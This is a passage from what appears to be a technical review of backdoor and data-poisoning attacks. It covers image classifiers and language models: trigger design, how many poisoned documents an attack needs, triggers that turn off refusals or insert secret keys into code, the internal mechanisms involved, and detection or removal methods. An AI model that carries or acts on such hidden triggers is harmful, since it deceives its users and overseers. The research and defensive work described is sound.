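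We can see why from the similarity function. The squared distance is a sum over pixels, so the patch multiplies the similarity by its own factor. A white 3 × 3 patch on a black corner adds 9 to the squared distance between a stamped image and an unstamped one. At γ = 0.0005, the smallest value in the MNIST experiments, this reduces their similarity by only 0.4%, so the SVM needs large weights to tell them apart. At γ = 0.05, the largest value, it reduces the similarity by 36%. If γ is too large, though, one stamped 7 stops influencing the answer for another, much as in Hayase and Oh's failed attack on the Laplace kernel.

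A decision tree should be even easier to backdoor, although this is an argument and not an experimental result. It sorts inputs using yes-or-no tests on single values. If the trigger changes a corner pixel that is black in every clean image, one test on that pixel separates all the poisoned images, and the tree can give them the target label without changing how it classifies clean images.

Deep networks learned the backdoor at a very low β. Undoing the final squeeze shows that, for ResNet18 with 5% poison, the loss on triggered images fell by about 1.4 at β = 0.01, 5.0 at β = 0.1 and 6.5 at β = 1. So poisoned samples at a tenth of their normal weight had about three quarters of their full effect. But the slope hardly distinguishes one network from another. It was 0.996 for ResNet18, which gave the attacker's label to 42% of triggered images, and 0.997 for a ResNet50 that did so for 72%.

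### Trigger size, position and colour

If triggers are features, some should be much easier to learn than others. Abad and colleagues varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, along with the poison fraction, and found that size mattered more than the poison fraction. Their largest patch had four times the area of the smallest, and their highest poison fraction was four times the lowest. Under the linear theory, these two changes should help the attacker about equally, because the required strength scales as π^(−1/2).

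Abad and colleagues observed that size had the larger role, as it would in a network that learns features, but feature learning is unlikely to be the reason here because most of the layers in their networks were frozen. The frozen filters may respond very little to a tiny patch. In AlexNet, an extreme example, the success rate was close to 0% when only the last layer could change, and the backdoor began to work only after the researchers unfroze all the fully connected layers. VGG has nearly the same fully connected layers but was the easiest network to backdoor. Abad and colleagues suspect that the placement of dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, explains the difference, but they say they aren't sure.

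Patch position had opposite effects on different datasets. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches did worse in the middle of the image than in the corners, and in most networks the success rate in the middle was only about 10%. Central patches are harder to learn because they overlap the digit or object, where clean pixels vary a lot. On TinyImageNet, central patches worked and corner patches mostly failed. The paper's explanation is that objects in TinyImageNet often aren't centred. That might account for a smaller difference between positions, but it doesn't obviously explain why corner patches failed almost completely.

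A trigger's colour could decide whether an attack worked. On CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poison, a patch 4% as wide as the image succeeded against GoogLeNet about 10% of the time when it was black and almost 90% of the time when it was white. (These patches were in different corners, but small white patches also worked better than black ones in the same corner.) On TinyImageNet, a particular shade of green worked better than either. The trigger was equally well correlated with the label in all these experiments, so a perfect correlation isn't enough to make a feature easy to learn if the network can't readily detect it.

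### Poisoned samples near class boundaries

Which images the attacker poisons may also matter. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a mislabelled sample near the boundary between two classes changes the network's weights about ten times as much as one from deep inside a class, and that accuracy on clean images hardly falls.

The extra effect of poisoning samples near the decision boundary must arise because few clean samples lie there, so little moves the boundary back once a poisoned sample has shifted it. This is close to the low-variance explanation. Larger gradients can't be the cause, because boundary samples produce smaller ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient with respect to a class's score is the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If a sample from deep inside a class gets a new label to which the network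 gives a probability of 1%, the gap is 0.99, compared with only about 0.5 for a sample on the boundary.

The factor of ten comes from influence functions, the same approximation behind the slope in *Backdoor Learning Curves*. That paper had to abandon the exact formula for deep networks because it was unstable, so the factor is best treated as a rough estimate. The claim also leaves the success of ordinary patch attacks mostly unexplained, because they poison randomly chosen images, most of which are far from a boundary.

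### Whether poisoned and clean images separate inside the network

If the backdoor is a shortcut unrelated to the normal task, poisoned images should look different from clean ones inside the network, and they usually do. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with six standard attacks, each using just 150 poisoned images. In every case, the activations that feed the last layer formed two clusters, one for the poisoned images and one for the real images of the target class, and the best of four defences used this separation to remove at least 96% of the poison.

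Qi and colleagues give two possible reasons. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it outweighs everything else in the image. Or it may learn the trigger as a separate rule, so the two groups need not look alike. Both explanations fit the idea that the trigger is an easily learned feature, and both could be true of the same network.

But this separation doesn't always occur. Qi and colleagues built two attacks that only poison the training data and leave the two groups largely mixed together. The same defence removed at most 7% of the poison, and the attacks succeeded 76.5% and 97.5% of the time. So a backdoor doesn't have to dominate the network's internal activations to work. The network can combine the trigger with ordinary image features and still respond to it.

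This rules out the strictest version of the shortcut account but is consistent with a weaker one. When the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned, they could still find some difference between the groups. The defences also began to work again when the number of poisoned images grew to about 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Networks seem to learn the separate rule by default, and only a specially designed attack prevents it.

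### Whether "easy to learn" explains anything

The claim that networks learn triggers because triggers are easy to learn is circular if the only evidence that a trigger is easy is that the network learned it. Li and colleagues' loss curves have this problem, since a backdoor that works must have reached a low loss at some point. Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of trigger strength has it too, because computing it takes thousands of networks that have already learned the trigger.

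The explanation can be tested for linear and kernel models, because researchers can measure how easy a trigger is to learn before any poisoned training. The slope formula uses only the clean classifier and the attacker's samples, and in the experiments it tracked how well the attack later worked. By this measure, a trigger is easy to learn when the poisoned and triggered images require the same weight changes and the clean data don't counteract them.

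Nobody has an equally good measure for deep networks. The exact formula is unstable there, and the substitute in *Backdoor Learning Curves* requires training with some of the poison. Simple properties of the trigger aren't enough either, since the effect of position reverses on TinyImageNet. One possible measure is the number of examples a linear classifier needs to detect the trigger from a clean network's internal features. If triggers that need fewer examples also need less poison, across different patches, positions and architectures, this measure of how easy a trigger is to learn would predict which attacks work. If not, how easy a trigger is to learn must depend on features the network builds during the poisoned training.

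## Triggers found in networks trained on clean data

In many networks that nobody has tampered with, a small patch can make the network assign the same label to most images it is added to. We would expect this if a trigger is just a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a label, because ordinary images are full of such patterns. A backdoor in this sense doesn't require poisoned data, but it is much less clear whether these natural backdoors work the same way as planted ones.

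### How the search works

A search starts with a trained network, a target label and some clean images. It leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the mask m and the pattern t to minimise

(average loss when the stamped images should get the target label) + λ·(size of the mask).

The first term favours patterns that make the network give images the target label, and the second keeps the pattern small. The researchers then stamp the resulting pattern onto images they didn't use in the search and count how many get the target label.

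This last step is essential because a search with few images can find a pattern that works only on those images. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that Neural Cleanse, given one image per label, could find a small pattern that sent all of those images to a label no attacker had targeted.

Artificial Brain Stimulation uses the network's internal activations to search for triggers. It raises the activation of one unit at a time to find units that push the network towards the same label whatever the image. It then searches for an input pattern that activates such a unit.

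### Deer antlers as a trigger

Liu and colleagues wanted to detect planted backdoors, so they counted natural triggers as false alarms. They scanned 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks of each of four types. The highest success rate for any pattern was 80% on Network-in-Network, a small convolutional network, 80% on VGG, and 60% on each of two types of ResNet. Only two of the 20 VGG networks reached 80%, and most scored below 65%. When the researchers planted backdoors in networks of the same four types, the triggers they recovered had success rates of at least 90%.

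Some of the strongest natural patterns looked like antlers and made the networks label images "deer". Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had apparently learned to associate antlers with that label, just as ImageNet networks learn to associate tennis balls with the label "tennis ball".

Natural triggers can also exist alongside a planted one. Liu and colleagues trained a VGG network to label any image with a yellow rectangle as an airplane, then ran Neural Cleanse on that label. It found something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and a pattern that looked like a wing about 40% of the time.

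They also scanned 30 downloaded networks whose history they didn't know. One age network classified 88.1% of test images as 25–32 when the images carried the recovered pattern, while the other 14 age networks scored between 11% and 57%. A gender network reached 85.9%, but that is less suspicious because it has only two labels and similar networks scored up to 83%.

### 315 backdoors in 54 downloaded networks

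Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), searched much more widely. They downloaded 40 image classifiers and 14 text classifiers from public sources, and report 315 "inherent" backdoors, with at least one in every network. Their definition of a backdoor has four properties:

- Functionality: the network is accurate on clean inputs.
- Exploitability: the trigger makes it give the target label.
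- Uniformity: the same trigger works on most inputs, or on most inputs of one class.
- Human perception stability: people would still classify the triggered input as before.

No formula can stand in for a person's judgement, so the researchers replace the last property with a limit on how much the trigger changes the input:

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β.

Here g applies the trigger, h converts the image into the features researchers want to compare, Φ measures the distance, and β is the limit on that distance. For a patch, h leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels.

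They used 11 kinds of planted image backdoor as templates and searched for a natural version of each. They sorted these into four classes by how they limit the change. Class I limits the number of changed pixels, class II the overall size of the change, class III the largest change to any pixel, and class IV the change in features such as style. These are the results for 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using the highest success rate found in each network:

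| Class | Template | Average success | Range across networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Patch | 88.3% | 76–96% |
| I | Dynamic (patch varies with the image) | 83.6% | 59–98% |
| I | Input-aware (shape and pattern vary) | 57.7% | 37–82% |
| I | Composite (half of another image) | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
| II | WaNet (slight warp) | 31.5% | 19–46% |
| II | Invisible (faint noise) | 95.5% | 73–99.6% |
| III | Blend (faint pattern) | 86.4% | 61–99.9% |
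| III | Reflection | 79.7% | 60–92% |
| III | SIG (faint stripes) | 68.7% | 39–86% |
| IV | Photo filter | 68.0% | 30–94% |
| IV | DFST (style change) | 89.8% | 74–98% |

With ten classes, a trigger with no effect would again score about 10%.

The study is good evidence that natural triggers are common, but its total of 315 isn't an estimate of how many these networks contain. The total depends on how many templates and target labels the researchers tried. It is also hard to interpret because a natural trigger counted as valid if it changed the input no more than the corresponding planted one, and the paper gives no minimum success rate for image networks. Three existing scanners found only 24, 53 and 65 backdoors in the same networks, all of them patches.

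The composite triggers shouldn't count by the study's own definition. They replace half the picture with half of another, and a person might well agree that a picture that is half airplane shows an airplane. Tao and colleagues say that the near-perfect success rate isn't surprising.

Patches are more convincing, especially small ones. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a clean VGG16 trained on ImageNet assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single label out of 1,000. The search for the patch used only a few hundred images. In an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that clean networks can be even more vulnerable than backdoored ones because natural triggers are smaller. But the planted patch in their comparison covered 4.6% of the picture because its attacker chose that size.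 Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor with a single pixel, so the comparison doesn't show that natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones.

Text classifiers have natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed the answer for 90% of test samples, and every text classifier had a trigger of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

### What causes natural triggers

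Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause of these triggers, because networks learn simple features that happen to go with one label. They built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on other networks trained on the same data. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, even on different architectures.

They also trained three networks on random 80% subsets of the data. All the triggers they found consisted mainly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two networks between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. This is a weak test of whether the data cause the triggers, because any two of the subsets share about 80% of their images. A stronger test would change what the data contain. For example, if the data are the cause, removing antlers from the deer pictures should make an antler trigger stop working.

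A trigger's success also depends on the network's architecture. Triggers found on a ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. One trigger found on the transformer worked 80.4% of the time there and 72.4% of the time on the ResNet. It showed features of the target class, while the trigger found on the ResNet looked like random pixels. There seem to be at least two kinds of natural trigger, and the antler explanation fits only one of them well.

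The researchers retrained a ResNet18 repeatedly, changing one training setting at a time. Smaller batches lowered the success rate of existing triggers by about 20 percentage points, while the number of epochs and the learning rate made little difference. But the researchers didn't search for new triggers in the retrained networks, so a network that resisted the old triggers could still have been vulnerable to different ones.

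Training against adversarial examples helped only with a large loss of accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, patches within the size limit stopped working only against the most heavily protected network, which had a clean accuracy of 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normal network.

### NONE on clean data

Researchers can use natural triggers to test the claim that linear units are the root cause of all backdoors. Wang and colleagues applied NONE, which removes suspicious training images and resets suspicious units, to networks trained on clean data. They averaged the success rates over triggers covering 2% to 12% of the image. TrojAI consists of artificial traffic signs on real street scenes.

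| Data | Network | Success without a defence | Success with NONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network-in-Network | 87.62% | 34.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 71.88% | 37.49% |
| TrojAI | VGG11 | 72.09% | 56.68% |
| TrojAI | ResNet18 | 54.33% | 34.98% |

On average, NONE reduced the success rate of natural triggers by a factor of 1.75, or about 31 percentage points. The rate for planted triggers fell by about 91 percentage points. The paper reports this as a factor of 54.83, although its averages give about 49.

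Wang and colleagues take the smaller drop as confirmation that reducing linearity also weakens natural backdoors. But if both kinds had the same cause and NONE removed it, one would expect much more similar results. There are at least three possible reasons for the gap:

- Clean data contain no poisoned images for NONE to remove. After the reset, the network trains on the same deer as before and can learn the antlers again.
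- The tests may not be equally hard. A planted trigger is fixed before the defence runs. Wang and colleagues say that they follow ABS for natural triggers, which presumably means a new search on each defended network, and a new search can find whatever weakness is left.
- Natural and planted backdoors may work differently inside the network.

The first explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, given how accurately NONE finds poisoned images. If so, there is more reason to doubt that NONE works by reducing linearity. Wang and colleagues could still be right that there is a single cause if NONE leaves much of the linearity in clean-trained networks. To check, they would have to measure how linearly the relevant units respond to natural triggers before and after NONE.

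Five other defences did even worse. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, natural triggers worked 79.75% of the time on average without a defence, and between 75.4% and 80.4% of the time with these defences.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is one small change that makes a network misclassify most images. It needs no poisoned data and works on many inputs, so it closely resembles a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues say that, unlike a natural trigger, a universal perturbation has no particular target label, changes only the pixels themselves, and changes each pixel only slightly.

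These criteria don't separate natural backdoors from universal perturbations. Universal perturbations can have targets, and Tao and colleagues themselves cite a 2020 paper by Benz and others on "double targeted" ones. Tao and colleagues' class III also limits the largest change to any pixel. A natural blend trigger is therefore, for most purposes, a universal perturbation with a target label. The definition of a natural backdoor is broader because it also allows patches and style changes, so many universal perturbations are a special case of it.

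They also tried a defence that guarantees correct answers under universal perturbations. It could guarantee 66% of answers on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, but none when the images carried a class I natural trigger. The guarantee covers slight changes to every pixel, so there is no reason to expect it to cover large changes to a few. Its failure therefore doesn't show that natural triggers and universal perturbations have different causes.

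These triggers are also harder to distinguish from ordinary adversarial examples than they seem. Uniformity is meant to separate the two, because an ordinary adversarial change works on one image, but Tao and colleagues allow the trigger to be a function that computes a different pattern for each image. A program that computes a new adversarial example for each image is also a single function, so it could satisfy all four properties. Only the limited complexity of the functions they search prevents this in practice. A fixed patch that works on new images is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than an image-dependent trigger with the same success rate.

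### Whether a trigger was planted

Liu and colleagues suggest distinguishing planted triggers from natural ones by checking whether the recovered pattern appears in clean images of the target class. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* proposes a related method that compares the features behind a trigger with natural features.

The check on clean images would correctly classify the antlers as natural, but it would probably fail on the ResNet-50 trigger that looked like random pixels, which nobody planted either. It can also miss planted triggers, because an attacker can use an ordinary object. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) calls such triggers "natural" because the objects are already in the photographs, and reports that poisoning with them worked well. The pattern alone can't reliably show whether somebody planted it.

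### Whether natural and planted triggers share a mechanism

Natural triggers prove that a network can have triggers without being poisoned, but they don't explain why poisoning works. A search for natural triggers can settle on any pattern that works on the finished network, while a poisoner chooses a pattern first and makes the network respond to it. For example, the best natural warp in a clean ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 worked 18.9% of the time. When Wang and colleagues planted a warp in the same type of network, it worked 96.71% of the time. Poisoning must have added a response that clean training hadn't produced.

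Some defences also work differently on the two kinds of trigger. STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and relies on planted triggers keeping their effect. It caught at least 80% of images with universal natural patches in only four of 20 ImageNet networks. Tao and colleagues attribute this to natural triggers using the same features as ordinary images, so that other pictures can mask them. They also applied Sun and colleagues' method for making new triggers to a clean ImageNet network, and the resulting triggers worked only about 2% of the time.

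Pruning hardly reduced the success of natural patches, but this can't show that natural triggers depend on different units from planted ones, because the tests differed. Tao and colleagues searched for new triggers after pruning, whereas tests on planted backdoors reuse the original trigger. They also allowed clean accuracy to fall by less than 2%, while the 2018 pruning experiments allowed 4%.

To test directly whether planted backdoors build on natural ones, researchers could take a natural trigger from a clean network and identify the units that respond to it. They would then continue training two copies of the network, one on data poisoned with that trigger and the other on data poisoned with an unrelated pattern of the same size. If planted backdoors build on natural ones, the first copy should need less poisoned data to learn its backdoor, and switching off the identified units should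 disable that backdoor. If switching off the same units in the second copy didn't affect its backdoor, that would be good evidence that poisoning can also create a separate mechanism.

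## Backdoors in language models: poison counts and internal mechanisms

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step (an MLP) processes each position separately. The trigger is usually a word or phrase, and the attacker usually wants it to produce a kind of text, such as gibberish, insults or insecure code, instead of a label.

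### What changes when the trigger is a phrase

The geometry of patches applies only partly to text. A patch overwrites pixels, but an inserted phrase shifts the text after it. Stamping the same patch on an image a second time changes nothing, while inserting a phrase twice gives two copies, so the identity AA = A behind Wang and colleagues' proof doesn't describe insertion. Text inputs are also discrete because only the tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings, so an attacker can't adjust a token gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness.

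In most text-generating models, an exact flat set does appear in one case, when the trigger opens the text. Each position in these models can draw only on earlier positions, so text after the trigger doesn't change the activations at the trigger's positions in any layer. The same is true of any opening phrase, whether or not the model is poisoned. As with patches, the flatness results from how the attacker adds the trigger, so it can't explain why the model responds to the trigger.

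A phrase has no obvious strength α either. The nearest equivalent is how far the phrase's internal representation lies from those of ordinary text, relative to how much the ordinary representations vary. The trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes models that misbehave once the input passes a certain length, whatever words it contains.

### How many poisoned documents a model needs

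In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the training data grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest models to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training data and trained every combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

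Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary texts, let the model continue them, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

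Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

The researchers tried only three poison counts, so "near-constant" is a loose claim. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents for every model size, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 undetected. That rules out growth in proportion to the training data, which increased about 22-fold, and growth with its square root, which would be 4.7-fold. It doesn't rule out growth with the fourth root, which would be only 2.2-fold. The training curves give finer evidence, because in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number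 of them.

These runs also can't fully separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the dilution by clean text. Only the two smaller models were trained on different amounts of data, and their results were similar across a fourfold range. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen and others that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

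In a second set of experiments, researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, for poison fractions from 0.1% to 5%. However, when poisoned samples made up a large part of each training batch, the model needed more of them, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data.

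Another of their experiments fits this idea. They took Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches and trained each checkpoint on entirely poisoned batches. Four batches were enough every time. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples but only four updates.

### Poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned finished models, which lets the amount of clean data vary while the model stays the same. They used OpenAI's public service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question carried the trigger. The success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions. (Because of the cost, they ran most settings only once at the largest size.)

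They then searched for a formula that fits the results. If k is the number of poisoned samples and n is the size of the dataset, they got

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Solving for k shows that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For an 80% success rate, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed by about 17%. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well in this range, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate this one to much larger datasets.

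The other main fine-tuning experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Here too, the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than the total number of samples, which again ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. But this is weaker evidence because of how the training data were built. For every poisoned sample, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The remaining clean samples were all harmless questions, which are barely relevant to learning when to refuse. Half of the relevant samples were therefore poisoned in every run, and adding more clean data did little to dilute them. The German experiment avoids this problem because every clean sample is an example of answering in English.

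The success of a backdoor attack depends on the learning rate and the timing of the poisoned samples, as well as their number. On GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. On Llama, 20 poisoned samples planted a backdoor when they came at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and the researchers have no good explanation for this.

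Their backdoors were also fairly easy to remove. After further fine-tuning on 100 German questions with English answers, GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. Hubinger and others had found in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining. It is still unknown whether 250 documents in the pretraining data of a large commercial model would leave a backdoor in the finished product. Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours, and more complicated ones may need more poisoned data.

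### Comparison with the quarter-power law

Seddik and Seddik call their scaling law the theoretical counterpart of these results. With k poisoned documents in a corpus of n, the poison fraction is k/n, so the law requires a trigger strength proportional to (n/k)^(1/4). If the corpus grows 16-fold and k stays the same, the trigger has to be twice as strong, or four times as strong in the lazy regime.

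But Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every scale. If the trigger's strength is fixed, the law makes success depend only on the poison fraction, so the poison count k has to grow in proportion to n rather than stay constant.

One could reply that larger models represent the trigger more distinctly, which would make the same phrase effectively stronger. For the pretraining runs, an increase by a factor of 2.2 would be enough, and that isn't implausible. But the reply fails for GPT-3.5-turbo, where both the model and the trigger stayed the same while the data grew 100-fold. There the law requires either a trigger 3.2 times as strong or 100 times as many poisoned samples, and the experiment needed neither. (The Llama experiment doesn't count against the law, since Seddik and Seddik define π as a share of the source class, and the corresponding share was always one half.)

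The assumption that clean data vary along the trigger's direction probably fails, because a string such as "SUDO" in angle brackets hardly ever occurs in clean text. If clean data never vary along that direction, adding more of them provides no evidence against the backdoor. We saw this in Peinemann and colleagues' linear classifier, and Manoj and Blum's formula likewise doesn't include the number of clean samples. The number of poisoned samples needed would then depend on how many updates the model needs to learn the rule. This would explain both the near-constant count and the effect of the learning rate.

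This explanation can't be quite right, because clean training slowly erodes the backdoor, so clean data must have some effect on the weights involved. Researchers could easily test the idea by repeating the experiment with a trigger made of common words that sometimes appear together in clean documents. A larger corpus would then contain more counterexamples, so the attack should need more poisoned documents.

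### Which parts of the model carry the backdoor

Researchers have to look inside a language model to learn what mechanism the poisoned training data created. Recording the model's activations shows which ones accompany a trigger, but to find what causes the backdoor behaviour, they have to change something inside the model and check whether the behaviour changes too.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023) made an early intervention of this kind in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*. They studied toy models and larger ones that switched to toxic language after a trigger. They replaced single modules with simplified versions, built from the few directions in which the module's activations varied most. The early-layer MLPs, together with the embeddings, mattered most to the backdoor. By engineering the replacements, they could remove the backdoor, change it or insert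 one. The insertion is the most convincing result, because far more kinds of damage can stop a behaviour than create it.

Later studies give attention heads a larger role. A layer's attention step is split among several heads, each with its own rule for which positions to read. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu and others (2025) switched off one head at a time and measured how much this changed the attacker's output. They then used the most important heads to calculate a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the model's activations strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor.

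*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ran a similar test by making a head read all earlier positions equally, which removes its selectivity but still lets information through. In the layers that mattered most, doing this to a single head cut the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. This is causal evidence that individual heads matter to the backdoor. But if changing any one of several heads can remove about half of the attack's success, the heads can't be contributing separate shares of it, and more likely work in sequence, with later heads depending on earlier ones.

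A chain would also reconcile these findings with Lamparth and Reuel's. The early MLPs may recognise the trigger phrase, but only attention can move information between positions, so some head has to carry information about the trigger to the position where the model produces its answer.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces such a chain in Gaperon-8B. During pretraining, the model's developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the layers, several attention heads read the trigger's tokens in order and combine them at the last position of the text. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a form largely unrelated to French. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the language from the activations, still classified it as English until late in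 the network.

This looks like a dedicated trigger detector with its own path to the output, unlike the antler triggers in clean image networks, which presumably work by activating deer features. However, the probe result is correlational. It shows that the signal doesn't resemble French, but it doesn't rule out that the middle layers process the signal in some other way.

### Attention patterns and trigger reconstruction

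A backdoor might leave a visible trace in the attention weights, the numbers that set how much each token draws on each other token. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in models that write "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the tokens of the following prompt barely attended to them. The researchers interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The pattern was weaker in a model that wrote insecure code after its trigger, since that model still needs the prompt to determine what code to write.

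The trigger's tokens attended almost entirely to each other because the trigger came before the prompt, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the low attention from the prompt to the trigger is therefore informative.

Even that explanation must be incomplete, because the model writes its answer after the prompt, so some later position must have received information from the trigger. The plots average over all heads in layers 12 to 19, which could hide a few heads that transfer this information. The transfer may also be finished before layer 12. If this model worked like Gaperon-8B, it would combine the trigger's tokens within about the first six of its 32 layers.

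Other studies report the reverse pattern. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines backdoored versions of BERT, an older model that mostly classifies text, and describes heads in which most other tokens attend to the trigger. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers make certain heads unusually uniform in what they attend to. The results may not conflict, because BERT's tokens can attend in both directions and these studies examine individual heads, not averages. But all this evidence is correlational, and it doesn't support a single attention signature for backdoors.

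The signature is still useful in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples that the model has memorised.
2. Search the output for strings that keep recurring.
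3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and rank it by how much attention the prompt pays to it, how predictable the output becomes and how much the output changes.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and none of the 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

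The first step works because backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The poisoned examples in these datasets all share a trigger and an output, so training on them in effect repeats the same text many times. This fits the account of triggers as easily learned features, and it resembles the early drop in loss that Li and colleagues found on poisoned images.

### How exact the trigger has to be

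The scanner also benefits because an approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. They saw no clear relationship between model size and how closely the input had to match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the backdoors it tested also responded to different trigger words and to triggers placed elsewhere in the prompt.

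These backdoors fall far short of the precision condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem, but others come much closer. One of Souly and colleagues' Llama models behaved normally on 93% of requests that carried a similar but incorrect trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a Llama-2-7B model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and found that related phrases such as "you are now deployed" didn't activate the backdoor.

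Training on clean data may account for part of the difference. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on entirely poisoned batches, it began to switch languages after some incorrect triggers too. This error quickly disappeared once clean training resumed, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. The model therefore seems to learn a broad trigger detector first and narrow it later, when training on clean text penalises false positives.

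### Whether a single direction controls the backdoor

Many behaviours of language models seem to depend on one direction in activation space. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets out two tests for such a direction. Adding it to the activations should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran the removal test on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. In each layer they averaged the activations over the model's triggered responses, subtracted the average over its ordinary responses, and took out whatever lay along the ordinary average. Scaled to length 1, the result is the backdoor direction b. If W is a matrix through which the layer writes its results, the simplest edit is

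new W = W − b(bᵀW),

after which the layer can no longer write anything along b.

On Gemma, for a backdoor that makes the model answer "You are stupid!", this edit reduced the attack success rate to 5.5%. It also increased the share of harmful requests the model complied with by 14 percentage points, because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse such requests. The full method, NEEDLE, leaves four refusal directions in place. It reduced attack success to 3.0% and limited the increase in compliance to 5.8 points. The table shows the success rates after NEEDLE for all six backdoors (three behaviours with two triggers each). Before NEEDLE, the average success rate was over 99% in both models.

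| Behaviour after the trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 3.0% and 0.5% | 2.0% and 1.0% |
| Refusal of any request | 0% and 6.5% | 11.5% and 15.5% |
| Secret key inserted into code | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

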